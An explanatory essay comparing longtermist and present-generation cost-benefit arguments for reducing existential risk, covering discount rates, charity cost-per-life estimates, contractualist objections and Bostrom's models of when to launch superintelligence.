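Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the value of future generations. They argue that the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, are already justified by cost-benefit analysis. They also argue that the effect of further spending falls steeply, because measures against the same danger make each other less useful.

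They illustrate the second reason with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and the observatory would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. But if the government has already built the observatory, safer research would reduce it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

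This supports their claim about risk better than their claim about what longtermists should want. Suppose a longtermist policy would reduce existential risk by only 0.01 percentage points more than a policy based on cost-benefit analysis. With 10^14 future people, that difference would save 10 billion lives in expectation, which is more than the world's present population, so people who accept the total view have no reason to regard it as small. They do have a reason to settle for less if asking for more would fail, so the case for compromise depends more on political feasibility than on diminishing returns.

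The claim about risk also depends on how much passes the test. Ord expected a strict analysis to justify a notably smaller package than the chapter's, and a much smaller one in countries like the United Kingdom. Each effective measure that fails the test widens the gap between the two policies.

### What citizens would pay for the future

Cost-benefit analysis can give some weight to future generations. People alive today care about some things that don't benefit them personally, and economists can ask what they would pay for those too. Shulman and Thornley call this amount altruistic willingness to pay. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that people are worse off when the government disregards their moral commitments, and that agencies should count this loss in their analyses.

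American officials and courts have taken into account the value people place on things they don't use themselves. When the Department of Justice wrote rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay even a few pennies each for the sake of those who do. In 1989 a court rejected a government measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on knowing that wilderness exists, even if they never visit it.

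The government could use the same method to fund what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges for survivors. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these goods, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

One objection to counting this kind of payment is that people who care about their neighbours' safety also care about their neighbours' taxes, so an analyst who counts only the concern for safety will recommend too much spending on it. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people won't have to pay for the refuges we build. Another objection is that charities could do this work instead. They answer that many people will give only if they know that others are giving too, and a government can guarantee that.

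The $5 is an example, not a survey result. If the true figure were 50 cents, the budget would be $165 million. Future generations therefore count in this system only as much as living voters want them to, and longtermists who want them to count for more have to persuade people. Shulman and Thornley accept this limit and ask longtermists to commit to it in politics, both publicly and privately, even after governments have funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test. They fear that the public will otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to use the state to impose burdens on everyone else, and will stop listening to them.

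### Current American rules

The discount rate in the chapter comes from guidance that the US government has since changed twice. The guidance is Circular A-4, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version used rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Trump administration withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Department of Transportation, whose value of a statistical life Shulman and Thornley use, had already returned to the 2003 guidance on January 29.

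A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes, so it is more relevant to a $400 billion programme. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) cancelled the 2023 version of that circular too and restored the 1992 version. The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* updated some of the circular's rates in 2026, but the new rates don't apply to cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment.

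These changes make little difference to the programme, because Shulman and Thornley had already used 7%. They matter much more to people who haven't been born:

| Annual discount rate | Value of the programme's benefit | Weight of a life saved in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | About 1/7 |
| 3% | $945 billion | About 1/19 |
| 7% | $646 billion | About 1/870 |

The programme's benefits exceed its costs at all three discount rates. But at 7%, saving 870 people a century from now counts about as much as saving one today. An official who uses that rate will give almost no weight to the argument from the value of future generations, however large the future population is.

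The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, requires the U.S. Department of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of both risks over the next 30 years and a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. The law, as it appears in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so it leaves out the permanent dictatorships and ruined civilisations that Bostrom's definition covers.

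The first report came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months late, judging by the date in Pielke (2024), *Global Existential Risks*. In it, the research organisation RAND (2024) assessed the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising.

The law also requires the department to plan how it would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The law lists what the department's reports must contain, but the list doesn't include the cost of preventing a catastrophe or a comparison of that cost with the lives prevention would save. The next report is due by December 2033.

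## Charitable giving compared by cost per present life saved

The US government can justify spending millions of dollars to save one American life. A donor can send money anywhere in the world, and the best charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. Work on existential risk therefore has to be far more cost-effective to justify a donation than to justify government spending.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimated the difference in 2021. To cut existential risk by one percentage point, the US government could spend up to $16.5 trillion and still pass a test that counts only American lives. A donor who counts everyone alive could spend only $234 billion before charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell became a better choice. The donor counts about 24 times as many lives as the government, but can spend up to $3,000 per life saved instead of $5 million.

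Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme costs up to $80,000 per life saved, counting lives in every country. That is well below the limit for a government but about sixteen times the limit for a donor.

### What it costs to save a life now

According to GiveWell (2024), its top charities typically save a life for between $3,000 and $5,500. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life (*Metrics Report 2025*). Some of that money went to programmes with other aims, such as raising incomes, so the grants meant to save lives cost less than $5,000 per life.

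The next donation may achieve less than the average one. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered programmes that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. If saving a life costs $5,000 on average, it would cost about $10,000 at the 8-times threshold. But GiveWell isn't running out of programmes to fund. It expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026 and at least $2.5 billion for malaria alone from 2027 to 2032.

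### Alexander's $30 million

Scott Alexander made a quick comparison in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. With 7 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. GiveWell's charities could save the same number for about $30 million. A donor who counts only present lives should therefore choose those charities if spending $30 million on reducing extinction risk would cut it by less than one in a million.

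Alexander doubted that anyone would face this choice. He thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more and that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small.

The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed on both points later in 2022. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is the same rate as $3 billion for 1 in 10,000. Someone had recently proposed a fund for projects that could cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 for between $100 million and $1 billion. The upper end is only three times better than Alexander's rate, and estimates this rough can easily be wrong by a factor of three. As for tiny probabilities, a day's work by an average AI safety researcher must change the risk by much less than one in a million, and people still have to decide whether that work is worth paying for.

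### Lifland's comparison

Lifland then tested whether existential risk would still be a priority if future people didn't count. For each danger he calculated

cost per life = spending ÷ (lives at stake × risk this century × fraction of the risk removed)

| Use of the money | Spending | Lives × risk × fraction removed | Result | Lifland's final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion ($100 million a year for 30 years) | 8 billion × 10% × 1% | $375 | $375 |
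| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 8 billion × 3% × 1% | $104,167 | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion | 5 billion × 40% × 1% | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Animal welfare | | A tenth of the cost of bednets | | $450 |
| Bednets | | GiveWell's estimate | | $4,500 |

The estimates of the risks from AI and pandemics are Ord's. Lifland chose the 40% chance of nuclear war from a published range of 10% to 85%, and the 5 billion deaths are an estimate of the average toll of a full-scale war. For animals, he relied on an estimate that the best campaigns do about ten times as much good as bednets, after converting animal welfare into human lives.

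Every other option in the table costs less per present life saved than bednets, by a factor of 3.6 to 12. Lifland regarded these as approximate ties because many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that making existential risk a much higher priority than other causes may require caring about future people.

### Where the inputs are weakest

The AI figure depends on an estimate by 80,000 Hours, already several years old, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland wasn't sure whether this meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. He assumed the first; the second would have lowered the cost to $37.50 per life. No one has measured either effect. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the projects then available would achieve substantially less than 80,000 Hours had assumed.

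Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk in general, which he took from the proposed fund. A reader objected that this range was the price the fund hoped to pay, so it didn't show that anyone could find projects that cheap. The fund's proposer replied that the comparison could still be roughly right, but that many of the underlying guesses came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking". GiveWell's estimates come from years of research. A donor who compares many rough estimates and picks the best is likely to pick one that is too optimistic.

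For pandemics, Lifland divided the calculated cost by about 100 because his source called its estimate conservative and because he thought the same work would also prevent deaths in smaller pandemics. The second reason is a good one, since research on vaccines against extreme pandemics also helped against COVID-19, and by one estimate COVID-19 vaccines saved 20 million lives. But neither reason explains why he should divide by 100 instead of 10.

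The choice affects the nuclear figure too. Lifland said he was assuming that money reduces nuclear risk as effectively as pandemic risk, but his final pandemic figure implies that removing 1% of the risk costs about $2.5 billion, while his nuclear figure is based on $25 billion. If we use $2.5 billion for both, preventing nuclear war costs $125 per life and becomes the best option in the table. If we use $25 billion for both, preventing pandemics costs about $10,000 per life, more than bednets.

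All three calculations also fail to account for most people alive now dying of other causes before the century ends. Gregory Lewis estimated in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) that the average person has 32.5 years left, about a third of a century. If the danger is the same every year, on average only a third of today's population would still be alive when a catastrophe happened. The cost per present life would then triple, to about $1,150 for AI, $3,100 for pandemics and $3,800 for nuclear war. For someone who expects dangerous AI within 20 years, the correction for AI is much smaller.

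The estimate for animals is even less certain. One reader, who gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, calculated that campaigns for chickens are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's charities. But if only animals and people alive today count, most of the benefit disappears. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so hardly any of the birds that a reform would help have hatched yet.

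### Later donations achieve less

Todd accepted that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective. But he expected tens of billions to follow over the next few decades, and thought that donations at that stage would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. This would raise Lifland's estimate of the cost of saving a life through AI safety from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500. At the lower figure, AI safety is slightly better than bednets, and at the higher one it is about eight times worse.

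The same pattern appears in a simple model where each doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount, so an extra dollar achieves a tenth as much when the total is ten times larger. A commenter who had worked on estimates of this kind said they favoured AI safety over GiveWell's charities for saving present lives, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. Lifland was less sure that the early money had been well spent. Researchers didn't yet agree on how to approach AI safety, so there may have been no easy gains.

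The answer for a donor today therefore depends on how much others have already spent. According to Todd, less than $300 million a year went to the most important work on existential risk in 2021, and the total over the coming decades could plausibly exceed $100 billion. He still considered reducing existential risk a contender for the top priority, even counting only present lives. For it to be the clear winner, he thought a donor would need to value all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. The total view implies a much higher ratio, since 10^14 future people would outnumber us by 12,500 to 1.

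Alexander replied to Lifland that such comparisons settle very little. He argued that someone choosing between preventing their own death and giving chickens bigger cages won't calculate first. Effective altruists weren't following these numbers either, since they were spending more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined. Anyone who took the numbers seriously would also face a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether extinction would be less bad because it would end animal suffering. Alexander's own longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

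AI safety and bednets are close enough in cost per present life saved that ordinary errors could reverse their order, so a donor can't use the table to determine which is really better. People who care only about present lives might not have expected the two to be so close, given the size of the danger from AI.

### Lewis's estimate in years of life

Lewis had asked four years earlier what preventing extinction is worth on a person-affecting view. If everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 per year, and supposed that $1 billion could remove 1% of one year's risk. With these inputs, the benefit is

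247 billion years × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 years

which comes to about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges for his inputs instead of single numbers, and reported costs from $1,500 to $26,000 with a mean of $9,200. He also reported an expected benefit of about 330,000 years, which implies a cost of only $3,000. The mean is probably higher because cases in which the money achieves almost nothing have enormous costs per year saved. For a donor who goes by expected value, $3,000 is the better figure.

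The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions preventing extinction costs at least 30 times as much per year of life saved. It still compares well with health care in rich countries, which often costs tens of thousands of dollars per healthy year. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction is a good use of money on a person-affecting view, but probably not the best. He thought we should be suspicious if the same cause ranked first under every moral theory.

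Counting years of life saved instead of lives favours bednets, because they mostly save young children. Lewis's low estimate of the risk also favours them. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, his $3,000 estimate falls to $300. As he points out, people who think the risk is much higher or much easier to reduce disagree with him about facts, but don't necessarily disagree about ethics.

A commenter on Lewis's post described an earlier model that assumed 10,000 researchers could cut the risk from 7% to 6% in ten years. At £50,000 per researcher per year, this would cost £5 billion, or about £2 per healthy year of life, less than a thousandth of Lewis's estimate. The commenter admitted that the assumed effect was "just pulled from the air" and that the true cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

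### Whether to add up small benefits

These calculations add together tiny reductions in risk for billions of people. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism rejects this kind of addition. It holds that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person individually. In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to stop them is to interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final. We should interrupt it however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has as strong a complaint as the technician.

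Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, use this theory to defend bednets in three steps:

1. We should prevent grave harm to a few people before we prevent tiny harms to any number of others.
2. The same goes for risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and we can protect either Amy or the 200. Protecting the 200 saves two lives in expectation and protecting Amy saves half a life, but her claim is much stronger than any of theirs.
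3. Malaria charities reduce some people's risk of death far more than work on existential risk reduces anyone's.

Some of GiveWell's figures illustrate the third step. In 2024 it estimated that $57 million for Malaria Consortium would treat 7.2 million children with preventive medicine and save about 18,200 of them. Each child's risk of dying therefore falls by about 1 in 400. By Lifland's estimate, spending the same money on AI safety would save about 152,000 lives in expectation, more than eight times as many. But it would reduce each person's risk by only 1 in 53,000. Each child's claim is over 100 times stronger, so a contractualist should pay for the medicine even if Lifland is right about AI. (The comparison is a new calculation.)

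A larger budget could reverse this result. Extra money for malaria mostly reaches more children, while extra money for AI safety gives the same 8 billion people more protection. If returns didn't diminish, $7.5 billion spent on AI safety would cut everyone's risk by 1 in 400, the same reduction the medicine gives each child. Fischer and his co-author concede that AI work wins if extinction is likely enough and we can reduce the risk by enough, but they doubt that most people should believe this. They also say the danger must come soon enough to threaten people alive today, because any particular future person is so unlikely to exist that their claim is negligible.

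Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that considering the people who will actually die, even if we can't yet identify them, doesn't strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk. Suppose 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of dying from a disease. If their risks are independent, about 5,000 will die without treatment, and together their claims can outweigh that of one patient who is already dying. But if the same risk came from an extinction event, either all 100 million would die or none would, so there would be no group of 5,000 victims to save, and each person's claim would remain tiny.

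Curran raises a serious objection to her own argument. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the money needed to protect them could instead cure one dying patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism seems to favour curing the patient. She answers that a government can justify a programme of disaster prevention because, over many disasters, it can expect to save someone. But this answer makes the case for protecting one city depend on how many other places face disasters, which seems irrelevant to the people living under the volcano.

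### How much a donation has to achieve

If bednets save a life for $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that with 8 billion people alive, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction must cut the risk by

200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points

That reduction is 0.025% of a 10% risk, 0.25% of a 1% risk, or about 0.7% of the 0.38% risk that superforecasters gave for AI in 2022. If saving one more life costs $10,000, a reduction half as large is enough. If the danger is the same every year for a century, the reduction must be about three times as large.

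The table compares this threshold with published assumptions, including those of Greaves and MacAskill . (The costs per life are new calculations. They assume 8 billion deaths, except for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which uses 5 billion.)

| Assumption | Reduction per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, if early spending is very effective | 0.1 | $125 |
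| Lifland, AI safety | 0.033 | $375 |
| **Needed to match bednets** | **0.0025** | **$5,000** |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 0.001 | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole programme | 0.00025 | $80,000 |
| Lewis, basic inputs | 0.0001 | $125,000 |
| Jones (2025), AI safety, main case | 0.000011 | $1.1 million |

Reducing existential risk saves present lives more cheaply than bednets only under Todd's and Lifland's assumptions. The highest cost is about 9,000 times the lowest, and all the assumptions are guesses. Shulman and Thornley's figure is an average over $400 billion of spending, so the best projects in their programme could cost much less per life saved.

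A donor considering a $1 million grant needs to believe it will cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 40 million. No experiment could detect an effect that small, so the donor has to judge whether the project would solve a real part of the problem and whether someone else would pay for it anyway. Counting future people makes the answer much less sensitive to this judgement. With 10^14 future people in expectation, even Jones's assumption gives a cost of about $90 per life.

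## Decisions on which the two arguments disagree

Counting future people greatly raises the value of preventing extinction, but this affects what someone should do only if it changes which option is best. Scott Alexander writes in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that people who care about the distant future and thoughtful people who care about the present reach different conclusions "pretty rarely". He thinks most longtermists expect technology either to end civilisation or to solve most of its problems within a century, so both groups are trying to get humanity through that period. Shulman and Thornley make a similar claim about government policy.

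Alexander allows some exceptions. One is a project that raises economic growth by 0.01% a year, which would make the world only 1% richer after a century but 2.7 times as rich after 10,000 years. Another is slow work on improving a civilisation's values. He rarely saw longtermists do either unless the work also had nearer-term effects.

In his reply to Alexander, William MacAskill said only "maybe" to the idea that the two groups agree on what to do. He called any such agreement fragile because new evidence or more money for existential risk could end it. He also worried that people who care about AI only because of what it could do to them might decide that the benefits, which could include living forever, far outweigh the risk, and try to speed AI up.

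### How long to wait for safer technology

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom examined what is lost when technology advances slowly. If humanity could settle other galaxies and support vast numbers of happy people there, each year of delay means that an enormous number of people never live. Someone who accepts the total view might therefore think we should speed up technological progress.

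Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it. A one-point increase in the risk of extinction loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a delay of

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years

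On the total view, almost any realistic delay is worth accepting for a small gain in safety. But someone who counts only people now alive can't accept a delay of even a century, because nearly all of those people would die before the benefits arrived, including any technology that could have stopped them from dying of old age.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this second case for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks developing it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient is also in danger without the operation, just as about 170,000 people now die every day.

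His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

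(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

More generally, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the years left without superintelligence divided by the years left with it. If life would also be better after the launch, each number of years is multiplied by its quality:

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
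| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the model, such high risks are acceptable only because superintelligence would make life much longer or better. If it did neither, no risk would be acceptable.

The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But the model gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left. So 2.5% of people die during the wait, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life if the launch had gone ahead. That loss also comes to 2 points (0.025 × 0.8), so there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. Bostrom calculates the best delay for a range of cases:

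| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily as research progresses. If research makes little progress, there is little to wait for, and if it makes very fast progress, a short wait is enough.

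Even after the best delay, the launch can be very dangerous. When research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20%, 50% or 80%. (This figure, like the comparison that follows, is a new calculation.)

Someone who counts only people now alive should wait eight months, but someone who accepts the total view should wait much longer. On the total view, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as research reduces the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. With the same 20% starting risk, that means waiting about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%.

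Twenty-nine years is also far less than 10 million, because other dangers continue while research has less and less risk left to remove. If those dangers totaled 2.5% a year, the same as the yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, the two views would lead to almost the same launch date.

### How the fuller models change the answer

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions about what people want. The table shows the effect of these assumptions when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

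| Assumption added | Best delay from a 20% risk | From a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less the more of them a person has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient in the first case because it reduces the value of living for centuries. The last assumption makes them more cautious, since few people would risk immediate death for an equal chance of doubling the time they have left. But even with all three assumptions, the risk at launch is 18% in one case and 21% in the other.

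Another model allows the speed of safety research to change. Bostrom expects rapid progress once researchers can study a finished system, and then diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the final stage quickly and pause there before using the system widely.

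The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the delay. If better medicine lowered death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the 6.3-year pause would lengthen to 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate.

In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, since Bostrom himself says that a breakthrough could considerably delay the best launch date. He agrees with another reader that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable, but he doubts that many people would agree to be frozen.

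Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the right policy. A badly designed pause could move AI development to less careful countries or into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He also told readers of the forum version that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or claim to endorse that view all things considered. He thinks the view may be one part of a more complex moral view and that its implications are worth knowing.

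### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom strongly influenced his thinking about AI, finds this defence inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions policymakers may act on, even though Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

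Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and leave out most of what people want. Many people now alive, including him, want later generations to exist. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar complaint on the forum and adds that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry. His reply answers the point about families but not the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for possible future work.

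Häggström also objects that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom replied on the forum that one can study the benefits and risks without settling who should decide. That is true, but it means nobody would have permission to launch just because the calculation was correct.

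Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thinks that if earlier generations had reasoned in this way, they would have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. With Bostrom's numbers, the model favors such a gamble only if the chance of success exceeds 3%, which rules out staking the world on a medieval elixir. But under the simplest model, a past generation should have accepted a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. We would then almost certainly not exist, and the model would not have counted that as a loss.

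A reader of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much a little concern for later generations would change the best delay before launch. He supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's table becomes at least four years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight, which few people do.

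The same discussion includes a version of Parfit's comparison. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. On the total view, the second outcome is much better because the survivors could rebuild. But most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and the reader concludes that they should reject the gamble too. Bostrom answers that the simplest model shows when life expectancy rises, but not which risks are acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not.

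### Risking extinction for economic growth

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled a society deciding how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long society should use it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and society should tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

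A simplified version shows why. Suppose growth stops when society stops using the AI, but people keep the income they have gained. They should stop when

yearly growth = yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

where a year of life is valued in years of income. If AI adds 10% to income each year and carries a 1% risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' income. Suppose it is worth six years' income at the start. As people get richer, extra income does less for them, so a year of life becomes worth more by comparison. The stopping point depends on how fast this happens:

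| What each doubling of income does for people | Best time to stop | Total risk of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same amount of well-being | 40 years | 33% |
| Adds half as much as the previous doubling | 4.5 years | 4% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does, because they are exactly what extinction would take away. If AI promised nothing but wealth, many people who are purely self-interested would accept only a fairly small risk. Bostrom's much higher limits on acceptable risk come from the hope of living for centuries.

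If future generations would be permanently poorer without AI, adding them to this simplified model doesn't change the stopping point, since they share the gain as well as the danger. But if humanity could reach the same wealth later by a safer route, AI only makes that wealth arrive sooner. Bostrom's argument from 2003 then applies, and someone who accepts the total view should take the slower route. The same reasoning weakens Alexander's example of faster growth. If the economy has a ceiling, a tiny increase in the growth rate only gets humanity to that ceiling a little sooner.

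### Disasters that humanity could recover from

The two arguments also imply different priorities about which disasters to prevent first. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would cut the chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people by one percentage point, and the other would cut the chance of an engineered disease that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points.

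If we count only people now alive, the nuclear programme saves 0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million lives in expectation and the disease programme saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million, so the nuclear programme is clearly better.

To include future generations, we need the chance that humanity would never recover from the war. Ord's estimates imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. With 10^14 future people, the totals are

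nuclear programme: 0.01 × 1/50 × 10^14 = 20 billion lives

disease programme: 0.001 × 10^14 = 100 billion lives

The disease programme is now five times as good. But the nuclear programme would match it if one war in ten prevented recovery. Nobody has seen a civilisation recover from the loss of 5 billion people, so the evidence can't rule that out. Someone who accepts the total view and doubts that survivors would rebuild has good reason to make nuclear war a priority as well. (These programmes and the refuge below are hypothetical.)

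Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a large nuclear war, a severe engineered pandemic or a worldwide breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. Someone who counts only the present generation should therefore worry about these disasters happening during the wait for safer AI, as well as the ordinary deaths that his models include.

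The two arguments differ much more on refuges. In a hypothetical case, a shelter costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people. There is a 1% chance of a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, and a 10% chance that the people in the shelter would survive it and rebuild civilisation.

| | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| Refuge, counting only people now alive | 1 |
| Bednets for the same money | 200,000 |
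| Refuge, counting 10^14 future people | 100 billion |

No plausible change to these numbers would make the refuge a good way to save people now alive. A shelter ten times as large that was certain to work would still save only 100 of them in expectation. An archive of technical knowledge for survivors to use a century after a collapse would not be a good way to save them either. People who want humanity to continue for other reasons, such as the value of its art or our debt to earlier generations, may still want to pay for a refuge or an archive. But someone concerned only about their own death and the deaths of their contemporaries has almost no reason to.

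Alexander's claim therefore holds for most work that prevents a disaster, such as making laboratories safer, but not for measures that only help a few survivors start again. Such preventive work protects both present and future people.

### Whether survival is enough

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that improving a future in which humanity survives may do just as much good as preventing existential catastrophe. It concludes that even people who accept strong longtermism should not treat preventing catastrophe as the only long-term priority. This conflicts with Bostrom's maxipok rule, which says roughly that concern for future generations makes it the only one.

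The paper divides an action's effect on expected value into two parts:

existential impact = rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future if we avoid it

trajectory impact = new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in the value of that future

One of its examples is a world in which small terrorist groups could build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, so that the future would always be 5% less valuable. If a future without the world government is worth 100, provided humanity survives, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−5) = −5. The world government does more harm than good, yet someone who followed maxipok would create it.

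People now alive might make a different choice. A 1% risk of death costs someone with 40 years left at most 0.4 years of life. If that person's own life would also be 5% worse, the loss is equivalent to two years, and they should reject the world government as well. But if the government became oppressive only after they had died, they should accept it. A person who counts future generations equally should reject it in both cases. (This comparison is a new calculation.)

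Maxipok would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either close to the best or nearly worthless, and nothing we did could produce one in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this condition Dichotomy and examines three arguments that it holds.

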